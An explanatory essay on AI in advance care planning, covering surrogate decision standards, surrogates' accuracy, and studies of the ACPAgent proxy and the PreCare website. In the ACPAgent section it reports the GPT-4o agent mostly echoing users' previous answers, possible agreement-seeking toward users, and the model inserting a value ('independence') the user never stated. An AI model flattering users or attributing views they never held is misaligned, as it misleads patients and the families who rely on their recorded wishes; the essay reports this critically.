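# AI in advance care planning: decision support, advocacy and proxy authority

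## Deciding for patients who cannot decide

In advance care planning (ACP), people think through, discuss and often record their wishes for future medical care in case they one day cannot decide for themselves. In the United States, the *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* court cases helped secure patients' right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. The Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 then required that patients be told they could put their preferences in writing, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler recount in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Without such planning, someone else, usually a relative, makes the decision, often at short notice and with little knowledge of what the patient would want.

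### Capacity, and how often patients lack it

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular medical decision. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, lists four abilities that most writers agree it requires: understanding the relevant information, reasoning about it, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and communicating a choice. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, describe capacity as decision-specific because a patient may be able to agree to a blood test but unable to weigh up open-heart surgery. Capacity can also return, since delirium after an operation may lift in days, though advanced dementia is permanent.

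Many hospital patients lack the capacity to make decisions about their treatment. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 58 studies and estimated that 34% of patients in medical settings (95% confidence interval 25 to 44%) and 45% in psychiatric settings lacked capacity. An earlier review, *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), excluded people with severe mental illness and found a rate of 26% among medical inpatients, compared with 2.8% among healthy older people. Doctors were usually right when they judged a patient incapable, but they recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. In one hospital study, *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, 38 of the 52 patients without capacity were unconscious, unable to communicate or too impaired to give their name or date of birth.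 The other 14, whose incapacity was easier to miss, were identified through a psychiatric assessment.

The proportion of patients who cannot decide for themselves rises steeply near the end of life. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in US intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. Outside intensive care, *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) covers 3,746 Americans who died at 60 or older. Of these, 42.5% needed a treatment decision, and 70.3% of that group could not make it, or about three in ten of all the people in the study.

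### Who decides, and by what standard

An advance directive states a person's treatment wishes, names someone to decide for them, or both, and applies once they have lost the capacity to decide. The part about treatment is often called a living will. The person who then decides for the patient is called a surrogate, and a surrogate the patient appointed is called an agent. In most US states, according to MedlinePlus' *Health care agents*, a government guide for patients, the agent can accept or refuse life-sustaining treatment, and the agent's choices come before anyone else's. If the patient appointed nobody, most states have clinicians turn to relatives in a ranked order. If relatives disagree, the decision may pass to the doctors, hospital administrators, a court-appointed guardian or a judge. Some patients have neither a usable directive nor any of the listed relatives.

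Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the widely accepted order of standards for surrogate decisions. The surrogate should first follow any wishes the patient expressed that apply to the decision. If there are none, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate should turn to best interests, choosing what is best for the patient overall, only when nobody knows enough about the patient to make that judgment.

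Wilkinson and colleagues point out that substituted judgment contains two claims. The first is the counterfactual claim that the patient would have made a particular decision if she had been able to decide in these circumstances. The second is the moral claim that her surrogate ought therefore to make that decision for her. A person can accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

Substituted judgment and best interests conflict most visibly when a patient's values are unusual. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily and never wrote anything down about transfusions. If her family is confident that she would have refused blood, substituted judgment rules the transfusion out. A doctor thinking only of her health and survival would give it. In less dramatic cases, the best interests standard may not yield an answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The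 Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that often no option is medically superior, because the choice is between, say, length of life and quality of life, which people weigh differently.

Surrogates may not follow this hierarchy. Devnani, Slaven and colleagues, in *How Surrogates Decide* (2017), surveyed 362 surrogates who had made real decisions for hospital patients aged 65 or over, and asked them to pick the most important of 16 principles. The researchers expected the patient's preferences to come first, but 77.8% of surrogates chose a principle about the patient's well-being, such as pain or the chance of better health, and 21.1% chose one about the patient's preferences. Only 12% chose what the patient would have wanted, the principle closest to substituted judgment. These figures probably exaggerate the divide, since surrogates rated an average of six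 principles as extremely important, and a daughter who wants to spare her mother pain may well be thinking of what her mother wanted. Still, most research on surrogates tests their substituted judgment, which most of them do not put first.

### How well relatives predict

The usual estimate is that surrogates correctly predict 68% of patients' treatment preferences. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand.

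In these studies, a researcher asks a patient who still has capacity to imagine a situation. For example, a stroke has left them in a coma, they have been on a breathing machine for months, and they will probably not wake up. The researcher then asks whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. In a separate interview, the surrogate guesses the patient's answer, and the score is the share of guesses that match. The review covered 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, and more than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life.

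Surrogates' accuracy cannot be tested directly, because a patient who has lost capacity cannot report what she would choose if she had it. Earp and colleagues add that even a patient who recovers may answer differently from how she would have answered before. The 68% figure therefore describes hypothetical choices by people well enough to complete a questionnaire. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that accuracy is lower at the bedside because relatives there have to cope with grief and unfamiliar medicine, which is plausible but a guess. Accuracy also varies with the questions. On a subset of scenarios that the same team thought easier, many of them about familiar matters such as coma and resuscitation, surrogates reached 78.4%. A review of studies relevant to dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%.

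A high score can also mean little when nearly all patients want the same thing. A separate study with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, put hypothetical stroke decisions to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, and no treatment, surrogates matched patients in 192 pairs (96%). But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a rule that always predicts the most common choice (a no-information baseline) would have been right 195 times.

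A statistic called kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group answers yes. It is the share of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement that the pairs closed, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the tPA scenario, chance alone would produce about 95.1% agreement and the pairs reached 96%, so kappa is (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or roughly 0.18. That was the highest of the four scenarios. The lowest was −0.02, even though raw agreement across all four was 76.5%. One also cannot tell how much of the 68% in the larger review reflects knowledge of the individual without knowing how lopsided the patients' choices were.

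Part of the error seems to be projection. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in romantic relationships made end-of-life choices for themselves and predicted their partner's. Their predictions were similar to their own choices. Projection leads to errors when families and patients want different things, as they sometimes do. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of family members prioritised prolonging life, against 37.2% of patients, while patients cared more about staying independent in daily life (88.1% against 65.1%) and about not being a burden. A relative who projected a preference for prolonging life onto a patient who didn't share it would lean towards more treatment than she wanted.

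The evidence on whether prior discussion makes surrogates more accurate is less settled than the 2006 review suggests. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. However, *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations mainly made surrogates less likely to answer that they did not know, which is little improvement if their answers are no more accurate.

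Shalowitz and colleagues also ask whether patients care more about which decision is made for them or about who makes it, a question that accuracy studies can't answer. A woman might want her husband to decide for her even if he would choose wrongly and a stranger would guess correctly.

Deciding for a patient takes an emotional toll on surrogates. HealthDay's *Proxy Decision Makers May Have Lasting Emotional Burden* reported in 2011 that David Wendler and Annette Rid had reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates and found that the negative emotional effects often lasted months and sometimes years. Funer and Hempeler describe stress, guilt and doubt about having made the right choice. Earlier research had suggested that knowing the patient's wishes reduces this burden, but Devnani and colleagues found no difference in anxiety, depression or decisional conflict between surrogates who put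 the patient's preferences first and those who put the patient's well-being first.

### Why written directives often fail

A good directive would remove much of the guessing, but most people do not have one. KPBS's *New Medicare rule could make end-of-life care conversations more common, doctors say* (2026) reports that only about one US adult in three has documented end-of-life wishes. The share is not much higher among seriously ill patients. In a hospital trial, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, about a third of patients had a directive at the start, although three quarters had named a surrogate. Among the intensive care patients in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, 40% had a directive.

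The document is no use to a doctor admitting an unconscious patient if it is in a desk drawer or another hospital's records. Wishes that patients express in hospital don't always match their records either. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which patients' expressed preferences agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. In 2026, the US agency that runs Medicare proposed that hospitals should report, from 2028, whether they have documented conversations about patients' wishes. Ian Neel, a geriatrician, cautiously welcomed the idea in an interview with KPBS and hoped it would not become another box to check.

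Even a form at the front of the chart may settle nothing. Funer and Hempeler describe directives as often vague or inapplicable to the decision at hand. More detail would help only so far, since no document can give clear instructions for every clinical situation, as Shalowitz and colleagues argue. Forms also age. People may change their minds at any time, and MedlinePlus advises them to tell their doctor and their agent when they do, but little in ordinary life prompts anyone to reread a form from ten years ago. (Whether earlier wishes should bind someone who has since changed is a dispute of its own.)

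*Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* provides the best evidence on the other side. It found that 67.6% of the people who needed a decision and lacked capacity had a directive. Of those who had asked for limited care, 83.2% received it, and of those who had asked for comfort care, 97.1% did. Only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five of them received it. These results are encouraging, but the information came from survey proxies answering after the death, whose memory of what the patient wanted may have drifted towards what happened. "Limited care" is also a broad category, so a hospital can honour it while the family still disagrees about whether to use a particular machine.

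### A form, a daughter and a son

In an invented case, Ruth, who is 74, has a large stroke. Ten days later she is still on a ventilator and cannot speak or follow instructions. Her doctors need to know within the week whether to cut an opening in her windpipe, so she can stay on the ventilator longer, and whether to put in a feeding tube. If they do both, they expect her to survive. She would probably need nursing care for the rest of her life and have little speech, though they think she has perhaps a one in five chance of going home with help. Her file contains a form she signed at 66, with one relevant sentence: "I do not want prolonged life support." She named no agent, and the law where she lives ranks her two children equally as decision-makers.

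The daughter thinks the sentence settles the question. To her, ten days on a machine is already prolonged, and the operation would only prolong it further. She remembers her mother coming home from a visit to a nursing home and saying she would rather be dead. The son was in the room when Ruth signed. Their father had just spent his last four months on a ventilator with no prospect of coming off it, and the son is sure that is what she meant by "prolonged". He also remembers that after her hip replacement at 71, she hated the exercises but did every one.

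Families in this position often have a directive or an earlier conversation to guide them. *Family Perceptions of Quality of End-of-Life Care in Stroke* covers 66 patients who died, whose surrogates were mostly their children. Fewer than half of the surrogates reported a formal directive, but most recalled an earlier conversation about treatment. Ruth's children have both and still cannot decide what to do.

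The form does not specify when "prolonged" begins, or whether Ruth meant time on the ventilator or her chance of recovery. If she meant her chance of recovery, it is unclear whether one in five was enough for her, and whether going home with help and little speech counted as recovery. Nobody can tell from her sentence whether she would have accepted a middle course of three more weeks on the ventilator, then a decision to stop if she has not improved. The form does not cover the feeding tube, or antibiotics if she develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether she would sign the same sentence at 74, or whether she would have wanted her children to overrule it if they agreed with each other.

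If Ruth's children come to agree that she would have refused the operation, substituted judgment counts against operating. Her doctor, who has watched other patients adapt to severe disability, might still think that she would come to enjoy her grandchildren's visits, which is a reason to operate under the best interests standard. If the children still disagree, at least one of them is wrong about their mother, and they can't tell which from the accuracy research, because its 68% figure is an average over other families.

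An AI might fill some of these gaps. A program could have asked Ruth at 66 what she meant by "prolonged", and asked her again at 70. Another might estimate from her letters and medical records what she would choose now. Under some proposals, an AI would even argue for her wishes at the bedside, or decide when her children cannot. But by that stage the family also needs to know whose interpretation of her wishes should prevail, and a better prediction would not tell them that.

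## The study that asked people to train an AI proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to each spend a workshop training an AI agent, ACPAgent, to decide on their behalf whether doctors should try to restart their heart. The researchers built ACPAgent mainly to get participants talking about what role, if any, they would give such an agent.

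The researchers knew of little earlier work on handing decisions this personal and risky to an AI. CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, gave the paper an honourable mention, which goes to the top 5% of more than 6,000 submissions, according to NUS Saw Swee Hock School of Public Health's *ACM CHI 2026*. The headline figure, that participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, is easy to misread, and most of what is interesting about the study lies elsewhere.

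### Fifteen volunteers

The researchers advertised on social media for people with experience of life-limiting illness, either their own or that of someone close to them. The 15 participants were all 40 or older, with an average age of 53, and seven were women. Most had a degree. Thirteen had come across ACP before, and 11 had used digital or AI tools for decisions about their health, so the group was unusually well prepared for the task.

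Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. People like them are the main reason for the research. Kenny Choo, who led the team, argues in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that comparing an AI with a loving and well-informed relative is misleading. He says a growing number of people will have a choice between an AI and a stranger, or between an AI and nothing.

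Singapore's law also shaped what participants could imagine. According to *Introduction to Advance Care Planning (ACP)*, an official guide from the Agency for Integrated Care, a plan helps relatives and clinicians act in a person's best interests, based on that person's earlier wishes. The plan has no legal force. Residents can appoint a proxy through a legally binding lasting power of attorney, but doctors do not have to follow the plan or the proxy's instructions when deciding about resuscitation. A participant who wanted ACPAgent to have the final say on resuscitation was therefore asking for a power that no human proxy in Singapore has.

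### How the training worked

Every decision in the study concerned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart with chest compressions, electric shocks and drugs. Participants first watched a two-minute video about ACP and read an information sheet on CPR. According to the sheet, fewer than 17% of hospital patients who receive CPR survive and leave hospital, and it succeeds in fewer than 5% of people with end-stage chronic illness. The sheet also listed broken ribs and severe brain injury among the possible complications.

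Participants then picked the daily activities that mattered to them, such as time with loved ones, and chose from seven common goals of care, such as prolonging life or avoiding being a burden. They also rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and how much expense they would accept for a longer life.

Five scenarios followed, in a fixed order that ran roughly from better to worse:

1. A sudden but treatable event, such as an infection.
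2. Cancer that has spread and become incurable, in a patient who still feels mostly well and has one or two years to live.
3. Severe side effects from chemotherapy, which leave the patient bedbound and in need of help with daily activities.
4. A long period of dependency that ends in a nursing home, with worries about money and the burden on carers.
5. The last weeks of life, with reduced consciousness, unclear earlier wishes and relatives who disagree about CPR.

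In each round, participants read the scenario, chose for or against CPR and wrote down why. Only then could they press a button to reveal the agent's recommendation, so the agent could not influence their first choice in that round. The recommendation came with an account of the agent's reasoning, a sentence beginning "I think you would choose", a list of reasons and a plain yes or no. Participants then reported whether the recommendation fitted their own decision, explained why, and added anything the agent should have considered. They could also adjust their preferences before the next scenario, and nine did so at least once.

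After the fifth round, participants discussed the experience in groups of three or four. The whole workshop lasted two and a half hours, according to *Acts of Configuration* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper about a later part of the same sessions.

ACPAgent ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and participants' "training" changed only the instructions sent to the model, not the model itself. Before each recommendation, the program added the participant's preferences and their answers from the previous round to those instructions, but left out answers from earlier rounds. The researchers told participants about this and reminded them when necessary. Yet the instructions described GPT-4o as having long-term memory and directed it to reason cumulatively across rounds, which it had no means of doing.

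The simulation seems to have held participants' attention. They reported that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of their 75 decisions (76%). Several were still questioning the scenarios in the discussion afterwards. Participant 3, for example, wanted to know what kind of stroke the patient had suffered, and whether "bedridden" meant staying in bed all the time.

### What the 86.7% measures

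Participants reported that the agent's recommendation fitted their own decision in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant accepted its recommendation after reading its reasons. A test of whether the agent could predict what people wanted should not count those nine as matches, which leaves 56 of 75 (74.7%).

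The next comparison is with the no-information baseline, which always predicts the most common choice. The paper lists every choice and recommendation, and all the figures in this table are calculated from that list.

| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR | Agent matched the participant's choice | Most common choice matched | Agent repeated the participant's previous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
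| 1. Treatable event | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | no previous choice |
| 2. Incurable cancer, still well | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 3. Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 4. Nursing home, cost and burden | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 5. Last weeks, family conflict | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| All | 32 of 75 | 56 of 75 (74.7%) | 53 of 75 (70.7%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |

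Always predicting the most common choice would have matched 53 decisions, three fewer than ACPAgent. With 15 people answering five questions each, a gap of three could easily be luck. This baseline has an unfair advantage because nobody knew the most common choices in advance, but someone who had read only the scenarios could have guessed that they would be CPR in the first two and no CPR in the last three.

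The 74.7% figure can't be meaningfully compared with relatives' average score of 68% in accuracy studies. Those studies used different scenarios and participants, and the Singapore workshops did not ask any relatives to guess.

### An agent that repeated the last answer

The worked example for round two in the paper's appendix suggests that the instructions to GPT-4o did not include the participant's current choice. The example contains the scenario, the participant's preferences, the choice from round one and the reasons for it, and the feedback on the agent's last recommendation. The matches therefore count as predictions rather than copies, but the model had access to the same person's answer to a similar question from a few minutes earlier.

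ACPAgent appears to have relied almost completely on that earlier answer. From the second round on, its recommendation was the same as the participant's previous choice in 57 of 60 cases. Some repetition would be expected from people with settled views, so the cases where participants changed their choice are more informative. Participants did so 17 times, and the agent's recommendation matched the new choice twice. Overall, ACPAgent matched 44 of the 60 choices, compared with 43 for a program that simply repeated the previous answer.

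The problem is clearest in the third scenario. Six people who had wanted CPR when they imagined having a year or two left to live no longer wanted it when they imagined being bedbound, but the agent still recommended it to five of them. One of the five, participant 4, told her group that the agent had once suggested CPR after she had refused it, and that her confidence in it would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. Participant 13, however, said the agent "just followed what I want", and participant 14, who chose CPR five times and got the same recommendation each time, found it too agreeable to learn much from.

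In the first round, the agent had only each person's stated preferences to work from, with no earlier answers. It matched the choices of 12 of the 15 people, as many as it would have matched by always recommending CPR. The study therefore offers very little evidence that the agent could infer a person's choice from their stated values, which a proxy would have to do in a situation the patient never considered. A newer model might do better, as might GPT-4o with different instructions, since it was told to use past decisions and did so.

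### The nine contradictions that participants accepted

The researchers had not expected participants to side with the agent against their own first choice. They took it as a sign that influence ran both ways between participants and the agent. That reading is reasonable, but the workshop did not include a second vote on CPR, so a participant who said the recommendation fitted may have changed her mind, or may have thought the reasoning fair while still preferring her own answer.

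Participant 7 shows how hard these cases are to interpret. The agent contradicted this participant's choice in three of the five rounds, but the participant reported agreement in four, so at least two of the nine accepted contradictions came from this person. In the discussion afterwards, the same participant argued that a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make.

Choo told Asia Research News that the 86.7% agreement rate should not be treated as a measure of success. High agreement could mean that the system had captured someone's values. It could equally come from acquiescence, automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine's output) or a model that tends to agree with its users. The setting somewhat encouraged acquiescence, since one researcher was observing for every one or two participants.

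Participants may also have accepted some of the agent's contradictions because it was repeating their own earlier choices. In 15 of the 19 cases where it contradicted a participant, it recommended what that person had chosen in the previous round. At least five of the nine contradictions that participants accepted were therefore their own last answers, with a page of fluent reasons added, so calling them "persuasion" overstates the agent's independence. Some participants may have felt that the agent had reminded them of something they cared about, and others may have disliked looking inconsistent.

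An agent can also influence someone who already agrees with it. Participant 6 refused CPR in all five scenarios and the agent recommended against it every time, so it did not change her choices. She valued the language it gave her. She said she did not know how to speak for herself, but the bot could "give me words that describe what I'm feeling", which became the title of the paper. Choo sees this as both the agent's appeal and its biggest risk, because a person who adopts a model's phrasing may adopt a position along with it. *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* calls the problem "authorship blur".

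The paper's appendix includes, apparently by accident, an example of GPT-4o adding a value the user never expressed. Its sample recommendation lists preserving independence as one of the user's key values, but the sample user had chosen time with loved ones, avoiding pain and avoiding being a burden, and had never mentioned independence. Because independence is a plausible thing for an older person to value, a tired user might well leave the mistake uncorrected. A daughter reading the record ten years later couldn't tell that the idea came from the software.

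### How far the findings reach

Sim and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. They kept the scenarios simple so that newcomers to ACP could follow them, but suspect this influenced the answers, since participants strongly opposed CPR when the outcome was clearly poor. Each participant attended only one session, the illnesses were imagined, and nobody's treatment depended on the result. Telling participants that the agent was personal to them may have raised their trust in it. They could comment on a recommendation through the form-like screens but could not question it or correct the agent's reasoning directly, so the study cannot show how they would have handled an agent that argued back.

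The study's focus on CPR is another limit. The researchers chose CPR because it is familiar and fits a yes-or-no question, but Ruth's doctors are asking about a breathing tube and a feeding tube, with a time-limited trial as a third possibility. Several participants found yes or no too crude even for CPR. Participant 8 kept wanting to attach conditions to either answer. Participant 15 would have preferred percentages and compared the bare yes-or-no answer to a gambling game.

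These weaknesses undermine the study's numerical results more than its discussions. Fifteen people are too few to establish how accurate an AI proxy is or how many people would want one, but their reasons for wanting one can be sound whatever the sample size.

### Two axes and four roles

The researchers sorted participants' requests into themes and placed these on two axes, following a framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. One axis is agent autonomy, or how much the AI does on its own initiative. The other is human control, or how much say a person keeps over the decision. Because the axes are separate, more autonomy doesn't have to mean less control. An agent can work out a decision by itself and still be unable to carry it out until somebody approves. The combinations of autonomy and control give four roles.

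| | Low agent autonomy | High agent autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Elicitor | Proxy with human sign-off |
| **Low human control** | Educational tool | Legal proxy |

The researchers labeled these roles themselves, and participants did not vote for them. Individual participants often wanted several things from the agent in one conversation, so the grid categorizes requests and cannot be used to sort people into groups.

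An elicitor draws out and orders a person's values while the person makes the decisions. Participant 12 wanted this kind of help because she could not tell how much suffering a scenario involved. She would choose CPR if she pictured herself returning to normal, but refuse it if she was going to end up on a tube in intensive care until she died. She wanted the agent to describe the symptoms and the chances, then ask whether her answer was still the same. Other participants also wanted figures for money. Participant 2 suggested a threshold, such as $500,000, beyond which she would not want to burden her children. Some of these requests are reasonable, but nobody can forecast how much pain a particular person will feel in an illness they don't yet have. The researchers noticed that some participants treated the scenarios as if they had a right answer that more data would reveal.

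An educational tool lets people rehearse medical scenarios and learn how values lead to choices. It ranks low on human control only because a rehearsal contains no real decision to control. Participant 4 felt that the bot had been training her to do ACP properly, although she was supposed to be training the bot. She would read a scenario, look back at the notes on CPR, decide, and then adjust her preferences. Participant 11, who often had to interpret at her mother's medical appointments, hoped her mother could use the tool to record her own wishes instead of leaving her daughter to live with the guilt of having guessed wrongly. Participant 5 knew that nurses guide people through ACP in Taiwan's system, and thought that an agent without a trained professional would be inadequate.

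As a legal proxy, the AI would make decisions for the patient that have legal force. Part of the case for this came from participant 12 again, an example of how freely people moved between positions on the grid. She would rather the bot decided than her relatives, who might want her kept alive no matter what, or doctors, who she believed were legally required to perform CPR.

Participant 1, a widow with young children, had a different motive. She chose CPR in four of the five scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. She hoped that an agent that held to this choice would spare them the guilt. A doctor who considered only her medical interests would miss the point of her answer, and a program that inferred her wishes from her attitude to pain probably would too.

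A proxy with human sign-off decides for the patient, but its decision takes effect only when a human approves it. Participant 14 thought an AI could leave emotion out of its suggestion and then let a person decide. Others wanted humans involved in different ways. Participant 3 trusted only the doctor, as the one expert on the subject. Participant 8 expected that families would need to be consulted whatever the records contained, so that they could have proper closure. Participant 4, who trusted her agent, wanted somebody to witness that she had trained it, because "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot". A witness to the training can confirm that the wishes are hers, which is different from checking years later whether the agent has applied them sensibly.

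One story fits none of the four roles neatly. Participant 15's mother had told him that she wanted a quiet death. In the chaos of her last hours, he panicked and told the doctor the wrong thing. He already knew what she wanted and needed someone calmer to repeat it, rather than a machine to predict her wish or take the decision from him. The researchers came to favour roughly that kind of agent, an advocate placed between the four roles. *Acts of Configuration* reports that participants preferred it to an agent that decides. That paper draws on the same 15 people and workshops as the first, so it adds detail but not independent evidence.

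## AI that helps people work out their wishes in advance

An AI that elicits a person's wishes or serves as an educational tool is used before the person loses capacity and has no part in the decision made afterwards. Several of the Singapore participants wanted this kind of help. Funer and Hempeler argue that developers should put as much effort into such tools as into predicting what incapacitated patients would choose.

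The best argument for stopping there is that the person can still object. Suppose a program had interviewed Ruth at 66 and summed up her view as "no long-term ventilation". She could have replied that she would accept a month of it for a decent chance of going home. If a program drew the same conclusion from her letters eight years later, when Ruth was unconscious, she could not correct the mistake. Her children would also learn far more from a record of the questions, her first answers and her changes than from one sentence on a form. And since Ruth would have made the choices herself, her family would not have to ask whether a machine's conclusion deserves the same respect as hers.

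### Copying a hospital consultation

*PreCare* (Hsu, Chou et al., 2025) describes a website that tries to reproduce what a good hospital team does in an advance care planning consultation. The first author, who has a medical licence, sat in on five group consultations, with 18 patients in total, at a leading hospital in Taiwan. Three teams, each with a doctor, a nurse and a social worker, ran the consultations, and the researchers interviewed six of these staff afterwards. The teams drew out patients' values with follow-up questions, explained treatments a little at a time, and went through the consequences of each option before anyone signed.

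One social worker recalled a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose every treatment. The shocked relatives kept asking questions afterwards and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, so the patient had to sign a new document. The researchers use this story to show why follow-up questions matter. But it also shows how hard it can be to tell whether questions reveal a patient's values or supply them, since the patient changed course when questioned by relatives who disliked the first answer.

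The researchers then built an ordinary ACP website using features of existing ones, and asked 14 people aged 19 to 69 to think aloud while they used it. Participants often complained that the site did nothing with what they typed. One had written that quality of life mattered more than its length, and noticed that the site would not flag a contradiction if they later chose aggressive resuscitation. Others left the site to search the internet, and one could not tell whether the answers there were right.

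PreCare adds three assistants to this website, all running on the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. The first interviews the user about six topics, including past bereavements, fears about illness and where they would prefer to die. It asks one question at a time, and the program scores each answer for relevance, appropriateness and content. A low score prompts a follow-up question. The team added the scoring after an early tester found that the assistant gave feedback but asked few questions related to the tester's answers.

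The second assistant answers factual medical questions. Users can open any of 33 frequently asked questions that four physicians reviewed, or type their own. For typed questions, the program uses retrieval-augmented generation. It looks up relevant passages in a database that the physicians also checked and gives them to GPT-4o to answer from.

Just before the decision, the third assistant asks whether the user has considered matters such as side effects, quality of life, cost and the work carers would have to do. It can also compare the options. The user then makes the choices, which follow Taiwanese law. They cover five kinds of condition, including irreversible coma and severe dementia, and treatments ranging from CPR to tube feeding.

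### What 24 users thought of it

Twelve people used the whole site without help, taking 40 minutes on average. They gave it 80.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which the average website scores 68.2.

Another 12 participants, aged 26 to 73, compared PreCare with the same site without the assistants. Each used both versions, in an order that varied between participants. They discussed three of the six topics with the AI and three without it, learned about medical conditions in one version and treatments in the other, and made their advance decision in both. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without. Eleven preferred the AI version overall, and as a group they also preferred it for exploring their values, for the completeness of what they learned and for confidence in their decisions.

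Hsu and colleagues conclude that the assistants significantly improved users' knowledge, but they report no test of that knowledge. Participants rated how complete their knowledge felt, and people can feel well informed when they are wrong. The word counts are also weak evidence of deeper thought, because the program keeps prompting users until an answer scores well. The study compared PreCare with a plainer website, so it can't show how close PreCare comes to the hospital teams it imitates.

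PreCare drew few complaints. One participant felt that the assistant's manner invited quick replies and left less time to think. Another preferred to see all the questions at once. A third became less confident because the AI made them realise they did not fully understand their options. That realisation may have been the most useful thing PreCare did for this person, who had been about to make decisions about life support without fully understanding them. The researchers, however, treat it as a source of frustration that a more empathetic assistant could ease.

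PreCare also summarizes the conversation. Some users, mostly older ones, thought the summary would help their doctors and relatives understand their reasons. When relatives object to a directive, the doctor often has only the form to show them. A summary might have recorded whether Ruth was thinking of her husband's four months on a ventilator when she wrote "prolonged". Hsu and colleagues did not test whether families find these summaries convincing.

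### What researchers mostly use AI for

Few AI projects in ACP resemble PreCare. Arioz, Allsop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*, reviewed 41 studies from 2015 to 2024 and recorded which parts of the planning process each addressed. Many addressed more than one.

| Part of the planning process | Studies (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Identifying people who might benefit from ACP | 39 |
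| Accessing and using plans to inform decisions | 37 |
| Starting discussions | 10 |
| Documenting and sharing wishes | 8 |
| Where discussions are recorded | 2 |
| Reviewing and updating wishes | 0 |

A typical system uses hospital records to predict an outcome such as death, so that staff know whom to approach about planning. Arioz and colleagues rated the performance of more than a third of the models as excellent. That rating mostly reflects how well a model forecast a medical outcome, and an accurate forecast does not ensure that a patient has a useful conversation. The reviewers point out that few of the studies supported core planning activities such as drawing out preferences. A second review, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Advance Care Planning* (Tan, Ding and Tang, 2025), covered 42 studies and found another main use, detecting ACP conversations, which can help a hospital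 audit its planning but does not help anyone plan.

The zero in the last row matters because wishes and illnesses change, yet Sim and colleagues point out that many people do not know they can update a plan. A chatbot could ask Ruth the same questions every few years and point out where her answers had changed, which few doctors have time to do. Arioz and colleagues suggest something similar, along with prompts to clinicians after a major change in a patient's health. This may be an elicitor's clearest advantage over a busy clinic, but the review found no studies of it.

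Sim and colleagues see promise in the language-model tools built so far. They cite PreCare and *The Benefits and Risks of LLMs for Facilitating Medical Decision-Making Among Laypersons* (Foo, Foong and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that such models can help people explore their values and notice where those values conflict. Foo's team designs tools mainly for family caregivers, who often have to make decisions they are unprepared for. Helping caregivers is sensible, since a daughter who has practised asking what her mother wants may ask her while her mother can still answer.

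### Why a choice outranks a forecast

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for prioritizing tools that help people choose over tools that infer what they would choose. One is that a wish a patient has thought through and expressed is direct evidence of what she wanted, whereas a prediction is inferred from other things about her.

Their other reason would hold even if the predictions were very accurate. It comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that signing an advance directive is an act as well as evidence of the patient's wishes. A friend might correctly predict that you would sell your house for a certain price, but the house is not sold until you agree. Similarly, a patient who signs a directive authorises others to act on it. A program that correctly predicts her answer does not have that authorisation.

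This argument is strong for decisions the person actually made, but most directives leave a lot undecided. Ruth's children still have to infer how her sentence applies to an opening in her windpipe, which is much the same thing a predictor does. A longer and clearer record would leave less to infer, though it could not cover everything.

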